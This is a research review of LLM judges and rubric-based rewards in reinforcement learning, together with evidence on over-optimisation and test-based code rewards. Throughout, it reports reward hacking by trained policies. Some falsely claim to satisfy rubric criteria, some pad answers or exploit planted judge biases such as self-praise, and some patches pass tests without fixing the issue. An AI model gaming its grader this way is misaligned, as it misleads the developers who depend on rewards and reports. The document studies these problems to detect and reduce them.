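Judges' bias towards a confident tone may matter more for training, because a policy can easily learn to sound confident. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists this among the known biases and notes that judges reward an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested judges for bias towards confidence, authority and formatting, and found that adding a warning about bias to the prompt helped. But its new tests used factual questions with clear answers, so the warning may work less well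 on matters of design or style.

Judges also tend to favour their own writing or that of related models. Measuring this is difficult because a model's answers may really be better than its rivals'. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) therefore measured how much more a judge favoured a related model than people did, then subtracted the corresponding difference for six unrelated judges. Some favouritism remained for most pairs of judge and model.

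This bias should do less harm in training than in comparisons between models, because every response in a GRPO group comes from the same policy. It affects training only if some responses in a group are closer than others to the style the judge scores higher.

### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Research on reward models had already given reason to doubt that accuracy predicts training results. In a synthetic setting, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and training results, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tried to build a better predictor by comparing 12 measures across 12 domains with the results of a real training experiment, in which crowdworkers judged the trained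 models.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores were a good guide to how well a grader works in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several responses and the grader picks one. For reinforcement learning, it concluded that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. This makes sense because reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the responses, while best-of-N sampling doesn't.

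Plesner and colleagues had 52 models use rubrics to grade Qwen3-8B's answers to hard HealthBench questions, then compared the verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement ranged from 50.9% to 95.5%, excluding one model that returned almost no verdicts. The highest figure was for Opus itself on cheaper settings.

They chose 12 of the models as training judges. With GRPO and eight responses per prompt, they trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench. They also trained the largest on legal and finance tasks from PRBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by experts. Three gold judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the policies on other tasks. The table gives the average of their scores on a mixture of hard and easier HealthBench questions, for nine of the judges:

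| Training judge | F1 against the gold judges | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.79 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
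| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Gemma 4 26B trained the 8B policy about as well as Grok 4.20, which cost ten times as much in the screening. GPT-oss-20B agreed with the gold judges more than either did, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.37. LFM2 24B, which agreed with the gold judges least, seriously harmed the smaller policies. Its F1 was below the roughly 0.57 that a judge could get by marking every criterion as met, and the 1.7B policy trained with it ended up writing responses about one token long.

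The most puzzling grader is Qwen3 8B, whose F1 on hard questions alone was 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B's. Training with Gemma raised the 8B policy's score on these questions from 0.16 to 0.34, while training with Qwen3 8B lowered it to 0.08. Plesner and colleagues could not identify the cause of the drop. Qwen3 8B was judging itself in that run, but it also pushed the 4B and 1.7B policies below their starting scores. Self-judging doesn't always fail, since Motwani and colleagues improved a model's fiction with comparisons by a frozen copy of it.

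Even good judges did not help the smaller policies on all types of questions. With Gemma 4 26B as the judge, the 4B policy rose from 0.15 to 0.31 on hard questions but only from 0.38 to 0.39 on the mixture. Easier questions make up 8/13 of the mixed score, so the policy's score on them must have fallen from about 0.52 to 0.44.

In finance and law, the choice of judge usually mattered less. Training with six of the eight judges tested in finance raised the policy's score from 0.23 to 0.45 or 0.46, though the F1 of those judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. With GPT-oss-120B, which had an F1 of 0.76, the policy reached only 0.38. By the end of that run, 96% of the policy's answers were hitting the length limit, which may have lowered its score. In law, training with seven judges raised the policy's score from 0.30 to between 0.37 and 0.43.

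Agreement still helped predict policy scores. With the failed Qwen3 8B judge excluded, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of judge, and F1 for 47%. But when Plesner and colleagues looked only at the 8B policies and included that judge, no single measure accounted for more than about a tenth. A screening test can therefore rule out a judge like LFM2, but it is a poor way to choose among better judges, and it failed to flag the Qwen3 8B judge, which ruined training.

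### How far the gold judges can settle it

Plesner and colleagues did not run controlled repeats of their training runs, and they graded the policies on only 140 HealthBench tasks. The difference between 0.45 and 0.46 is therefore not meaningful, and even the gap between 0.37 and 0.46 may be partly due to chance. The HealthBench runs lasted about 100 steps and used no effective KL penalty, so a longer run might have exposed flaws in the judges that these runs did not. Their results show that some cheap judges work well, but because they never trained a policy with a gold judge, we don't know whether a much more expensive judge would have worked better.

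The gold judges may also share biases. All three agreed on 81.5% of criteria, but this could be because they were correct or because they made the same mistakes. Two human experts found no errors in Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts, but they reviewed only 50. In the bias tests of Lukassen and colleagues, the typed decision models and the newer language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of computer-use tasks, found that combining several judges did not make the verdicts more reliable, because the judges tended to err on the same cases. Newer gold judges won't necessarily be better either. In *RankJudge* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 judged conversations substantially better than its successor, Opus 4.7.

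A bias toward longer answers, shared by the training judges and the gold judges, could have affected the results. In finance, the policies' answers grew from about 2,400 tokens to 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit, and in law, answers grew under every judge. If both sets of judges overrate answers that look thorough, their scores would rise without any improvement in the advice. Plesner and colleagues say they cannot separate useful detail from padding with their data.

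### Why equal agreement can produce different policies

F1 counts every mistaken verdict equally, but GRPO responds only to mistakes that change how responses in the same group compare. Suppose a policy writes eight patches, and a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Six patches meet five criteria each, and two poor ones meet three. Two judges each make eight mistakes, all of them wrongful acceptances:

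| | Six better patches | Two poor patches | Advantage of a poor patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.73 |
| Judge A: one extra criterion for every patch | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.73 |
| Judge B: four extra criteria for each poor patch | 0.5 | 0.7 | +1.73 |

Judges A and B both have an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 0.90. Judge A's mistakes have no effect on training, but judge B's make the policy write more poor patches. Fan and Yoon found that correcting a single undeserved award could change the sign of a response's advantage, and so reverse the update.

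The usual F1 also ignores rubric weights, so it counts a trivial criterion as much as a vital one. A better screening test would have the judge and a gold judge each score several responses to the same prompt, and would then compare the resulting advantages. This test would catch judge B only if the policy already wrote the kind of patches that judge B overrates.

Training also changes the responses that the judge has to grade, so its accuracy on a benchmark may mislead, as Razin and colleagues warn. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed during training that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 steps, the training judge gave 4,096 of its responses an average score of 0.83. The researchers had a language model regrade the 3,082 that made such claims, with instructions to quote supporting text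 and give no credit for the claims alone. This lowered the average for all 4,096 to 0.42. Some of that drop may reflect an overly strict second grader, but the original scores had also stopped separating good responses from bad ones in 41.2% of groups, where all eight responses received full marks and the policy could learn nothing from the rubric.

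## Experiments that track reward against quality

To track reward against quality, researchers save the policy at regular intervals during training and grade each version with both the proxy reward and a gold judge. This can show when the reward became inflated and whether the responses were getting worse, whereas regrading responses only after training can reveal just the inflation. The policy is probably improving if both scores rise, but training has reached over-optimisation if the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

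### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human graders, because having people grade every version of the policy would have taken too many labels. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and recorded the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

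They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as

d = √KL(policy, starting model)

and optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling keeps the response that the small model scores highest out of n, which gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

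best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how strongly errors in the small model reduce the score. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 responses, and falls when choosing from more. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

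Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, and only β changed with size. The gold score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, so reducing β from α/2 to α/3 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4 and nearly doubles its height. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

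A policy five times larger gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the policy stop changing sooner, so Gao and colleagues compare it to early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Quality declined even with a correction for length.

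The small reward models in the 2022 experiment were trained on the gold model's labels, whereas a rubric judge is usually not trained on the gold judge's labels. The exact curves may therefore not apply to rubrics, but later experiments found the same rise and fall.

### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three gold judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy during training. A criterion counted towards the gold score only if all three marked it as met.

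Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share that all three gold judges rejected. For example, if the training judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three gold judges reject the same 39, the share is 39%.

| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
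|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the gold judges before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that all gold judges rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

Under the weak judge, the policy mostly learned how to get undeserved credit late in training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, where the undeserved share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Under the strong judge, the share had no upward trend.

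The measure exaggerates the change somewhat. Even a judge that makes random mistakes at a constant rate will newly credit some criteria by accident at every check. Once the policy stops improving, these accidents make up a larger share of the new credits, whether or not the policy is exploiting the judge. The scores themselves show how much quality changed. In medicine, the gold score under the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, gave a similar picture:

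| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200 but still ended well above where it started. Each combination of judge and subject had only one run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Fan and Yoon got a worse result when they trained the newer Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as judge. The reward rose while scores from stronger judges fell. This may be because Qwen3-8B started out better and had less to gain from an unreliable judge.

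### How the judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases in which the judge gave undeserved credit, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement. For example, it might give full credit to a patch that rejects negative quantities when the criterion also requires the error message to explain why. In 34.6%, the judge treated something implied as stated. For example, a rubric might require the patch's description to warn that older programs will stop working, and the judge gives credit because a reader could work that out. The remaining 29.4% were imprecise matches, such as accepting a general remark about concurrency when the criterion names a particular race condition.

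The mix of errors barely changed during training or between subjects. It was also nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these errors. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of errors less often.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that marks every criterion correctly can reward a bad answer if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with it. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained under the strong judge with the untrained model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the gold judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

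| | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The training rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than foreseeing every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims.

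The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because nobody retrained the policy with more criteria about faults. Adding such criteria may not be enough, since Li and colleagues found that negative criteria worsened their results, apparently because the judge applied them poorly. The instructions for judging without a rubric may also have influenced the comparison, because they required judges to count false claims and to mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong. This is reasonable in medicine, but it favours short answers over the kind the rubric rewards.

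Overall quality still fell less with a stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. On HealthBench conversations, where the trained policy's answers grew less, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical rubrics. On HealthBench, coverage (the score on each conversation's own rubric) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness (the score on criteria that practising physicians had agreed on) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

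The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore gain more reward by naming extra items than by getting the key decision right.

Judges that saw no rubric disagreed in some fields. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In writing, both almost always chose the trained policy, which is consistent with the human preference for trained stories that Motwani and colleagues found. But in science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. The choice of gold judge could therefore reverse the conclusion about science, and human experts would have to settle which judge is right.

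### Biases planted in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's many biases the policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues avoided this by deliberately adding biases, in the form of bonuses for particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy learned to exploit some of these much sooner than others.

The more closely a rewarded feature was associated with successful answers early in training, the sooner the policy exploited it. The researchers divided the odds of finding the feature in successful answers by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. For blessings in medical answers, the ratio was 1.02, so the feature was about equally common in both, and exploitation began at step 68. For self-praise in the instruction-following task, the ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began at step 478. Training at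 first discouraged self-praise because it tended to appear in worse answers. The relationship held roughly across the six runs in which the policy exploited the bonus, but so few runs are only suggestive evidence.

If the same is true of software, a judge that rewards long explanatory comments may be more dangerous than one that rewards something odd, because good patches often have long comments already. Training would reinforce the comments along with the good code, and the policy could later keep writing the comments without the good code.

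The policy exploited a bias faster when it could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced self-praise 95% of the time but the required format only 66% of the time. In most runs, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps of the onset. But the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

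These runs also show that a benchmark can fail to detect the damage. After training with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the style the policy had learned also raised its scores from the Arena-Hard judge.

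### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy learns to exploit criteria that stay the same throughout training, so one remedy is to keep changing which ones count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) began by measuring this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench-Hard every 20 steps. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

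Their remedy is to hide a random part of the rubric at each step and compute the reward from the remaining criteria. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. Suppose one response beats a rival on four equally weighted criteria, and another beats the same rival on a single criterion with four times the weight. With half the criteria hidden, both keep half their lead on average, but the first usually keeps some of its lead, while the second keeps either all of it or none. Hiding criteria makes the reward noisier for responses that rely on one trick to score well. The researchers offer this only as an intuition for why the method works.

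The table gives gold scores with the full rubric and with about half the criteria hidden. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Peak, full rubric | Late, full rubric | Late, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
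| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

For the 8B policy, the late gains were about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The medical gain could easily be noise. The researchers repeated only one of these settings, the 4B medical run with half the criteria hidden, and got 23.1 instead of 26.2, which eliminates the apparent gain of 3 points. The 8B science gain is more convincing because it is larger, though it also comes from one run per setting.

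Even in science, hiding criteria only slowed the decline. The 8B policy still lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria led to a slightly lower late score than using the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria were too few to cover what mattered.

The method also works less well if the rubric has redundant criteria. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and hid each group as a whole. This raised the late gold score in all six comparisons they report, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain, for the 4B policy in medicine, was measured against the weaker of the two ordinary runs, and grouping scored slightly lower than the better one.

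### Repairing the rubric

A developer can also look for gaps in the rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the same language model attack a rubric and repair it. As the attacker, the model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, if the rubric only asks for the capital of France, the attacker can answer that it is Paris, in Asia. In separate roles, the model then confirms that the defect is real and revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

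Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better of two responses 70.1% of the time on average across nine test sets. The repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. The average length of the rubrics hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. When a model only described possible defects, without writing a response that had them, accuracy rose only to 71.7%.

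When three policies were trained on 2,000 prompts, the repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. They led every comparison that adjusted for length or style, so longer answers probably don't explain the gain. But the researchers did not track a gold score through training, and GPT-4.1 graded the results after GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model from the same family, had supplied the reward. The results are therefore good evidence that the repairs improved the rubrics, but only indirect evidence that they reduced reward hacking. A policy in training may also find defects that the attacker missed.

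*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the criteria add up by putting related ones into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if the response meets all of its criteria, and each group has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. How well this works depends on which criteria are grouped together. In the sodium bicarbonate example, the detailed answer with the wrong dose scored 0.81 and the terse correct one 0.55. If the two essential criteria form a group, the wrong answer falls to 0.62, which is still higher than the correct one. If the group also includes the pitfall, the wrong answer falls to 0.45.

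With these groups, Qwen3-4B scored 36.8 on appropriateness, compared with 26.0 for the ordinary sum, and its coverage was slightly higher. But appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss in this experiment.

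Another option is to have the judge list errors instead of checking for required features. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this on virtual try-on, in which a model generates a picture of a person wearing a given garment. The reward from a rubric peaked near step 40 and then collapsed, while the reward from counting errors kept improving. Each method was measured by its own reward, so the results show that error counting was more stable but are weak evidence about picture quality.

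### Knowing when to stop

Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the amount of optimisation as one of two safeguards, and the simplest way to do so is to stop training early. In the medical runs of Yang, Guo and colleagues, the 8B policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 31.2, while the one trained with half the criteria hidden averaged 30.1 late in training. In science, the corresponding scores were 67.5 and 57.4. The peaks are slightly exaggerated because each is the best of many test results, but a developer who can recognise the peak gains more by stopping there than by hiding criteria and continuing to train.

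A gold judge can show when quality peaks, which the training reward can't do because it keeps rising. The gold judge only has to grade a sample of responses. Suppose training produces 512 responses per step, and the gold judge costs 20 times as much per response as the training judge. Having the gold judge grade 200 test answers every 20 steps would add about 40% to the cost of grading, while using it in place of the training judge for the whole run would multiply that cost by 20.

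Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no gold judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how probable the same policy finds those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. Its correlation with the gold score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four main runs. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 points of gold score out of 100, while using the training reward to decide when to stop would have lost 0.45 to 1.81. But the gap doesn't reveal faults in the rubric itself. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

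*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the share of rewards at or near 0 and 1 as a warning sign. When a model repeatedly wrote new rubrics for its own training, that share rose before performance collapsed. Wang and colleagues had a language model search training logs for the start of reward hacking, without seeing the score that excluded the bonus. The best version of this method placed the start within 16 steps of the reference point in five of six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Each run had a single planted bias, which is probably easier to spot than the mixture of biases in an ordinary judge.

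Sometimes the reward itself falls, so no other signal is needed to detect the problem. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run in which the rubric score on held-out prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and dropped to 0.629 by step 45. Because the score on the training prompts also fell, this looks more like unstable training than over-optimisation.

### Why cheap judges can still train well

Plesner and colleagues found that several cheap judges trained policies well, and the gains also appeared in their gold judges' scores. This is partly because their HealthBench runs lasted only about 100 steps. At step 100 in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, training with the weak judge had produced more than three-quarters of the strong judge's gain on HealthBench, and the decline came only after step 200. Steps aren't equivalent across experiments, because learning rates and batch sizes differ, but neither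 Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment nor *Rubric Dropout* would have shown the decline if it had stopped at step 100.

A cheap judge also doesn't have to be weak. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, was among the training judges that Plesner and colleagues tested. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024, but a newer small model isn't necessarily safe. The reward and the gold score also diverged when Fan and Yoon used GPT-5.4-mini.

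The studies also measured different things. Plesner and colleagues had gold judges assess how many rubric criteria the trained policies met. By that measure, even the policy trained with the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run improved. The large losses appeared when judges compared whole answers without a rubric, or used physicians' criteria that were not used in training. Training with a weak judge can therefore make a policy meet more criteria while its answers get worse overall. Plesner and colleagues made no such comparison, and their policies' answers in law and finance also grew longer. Language models supplied the gold scores in all of these medical experiments, so it remains unknown how often physicians would prefer the untrained model's answers.

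## Software quality as a reward

Open-source maintainers already grade finished work when they read a proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project's code. They consider whether the change works and whether they want to maintain it for years. Their decisions can therefore show how much the usual RLVR reward for code, passing the tests, leaves out.

### What maintainers turn down

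In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published such a comparison. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents ran on five models from mid-2024 to late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the patch.

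Maintainers' decisions are noisy too. METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of the issues and maintainers would merge them on 25%, a gap of 35 percentage points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 raises the merge rate to 37% and narrows the gap to 23 points. Averaged over the five models, the actual gap was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after it. Even with the correction, maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

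Some of the rejected patches passed the tests without fixing the issue, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. Better tests could catch many of these failures. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which ordinary tests don't check. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches fell short on code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

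As a noisy grader of mergeability, tests wrongly accept many patches and wrongly reject few. In the example above, 63 of every hundred patches are unmergeable and 23 of those pass, so b is about 0.37. METR found only one issue in 27 where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge, so a is close to 1. If these errors were random, training on tests would still make patches more mergeable, only more slowly. Merge rates did rise with newer models, perhaps by about 10 points a year less than test scores. That difference is weak evidence, because it shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, among models that led the field when they came out.

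METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after review. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so questions of large-scale design would rarely have come up.

The agents in this study are also old by now. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) combined a review of 628 studies with new experiments, some of them on thirteen current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. More capable models wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not faster code. Frontier agents still produced working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a security benchmark drawn from real projects. Programs and language models did most of the grading, so these results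 do not show how many of the new models' patches a maintainer would merge.

### Tests that reject good patches

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark meant to be harder and more realistic than SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the real share could be higher because both reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

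Many of the broken tasks have tests that require details the prompt doesn't mention, or prompts that leave out or contradict what the tests require. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. OpenAI attributes the overly strict tests to the fact that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one change, not to define every acceptable solution.

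The pass rate of frontier models on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Lax tests could explain part of this. A model could also have guessed a hidden requirement or seen the real patch in its training data.

OpenAI audited a benchmark, but similar tests would cause similar problems if used as a reward. A lax test reinforces incomplete fixes. Suppose a strict test requires a function name that the prompt never gives, and a policy writes eight patches of equal quality. If none uses that name, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If exactly one does, GRPO gives that patch an advantage of +2.65, and training reinforces a lucky guess over seven others that were just as good.

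Developers therefore screen their tests before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model from Xiaomi, describes running each task's tests before and after applying the reference patch, where there is one. The tests for the issue must fail before the patch and pass after it, and the results must stay the same over eight reruns. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds a judge that examines passing submissions and gives zero reward to those that exploited the tests. Even with these checks, a correct patch with a tangled design gets the full reward.

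### Programs that read the code

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using test results as the main reward for fixing issues whenever a project has tests, and other signals only as support. Static analysis is an obvious supporting signal. A static analyser looks for defects in code without running it, so it is fast and needs neither tests nor a reference solution.

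Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, used two kinds of analyser. For security, they built one that traces how data moves through a program. If a user's input can reach a database command without a safeguard, an attacker may be able to slip in commands of their own, and the analyser reports a flaw. For maintainability, they used MyPy, which checks the types of values in Python code and complains if, for example, a function doesn't declare what type it returns. Their reward was

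reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

where quality is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise. A program that doesn't run gets −1. With α = 0.5, a clean program that passes eight of ten tests gets 0.9. A program that passes every test but lacks one type declaration gets 0.5, the same as a clean program that runs and fails every test. A graded score would be less abrupt. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes one that converts the complaints of another analyser, Pylint, into a number between 0 and 1.

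Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with PPO. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the seven-billion-parameter model's programs passed, on database queries and on short programming problems:

| Reward | Queries: correct | Queries: secure | Queries: both | Problems: correct | Problems: clean | Problems: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
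| Tests only | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Analyser only | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| Tests and analyser | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

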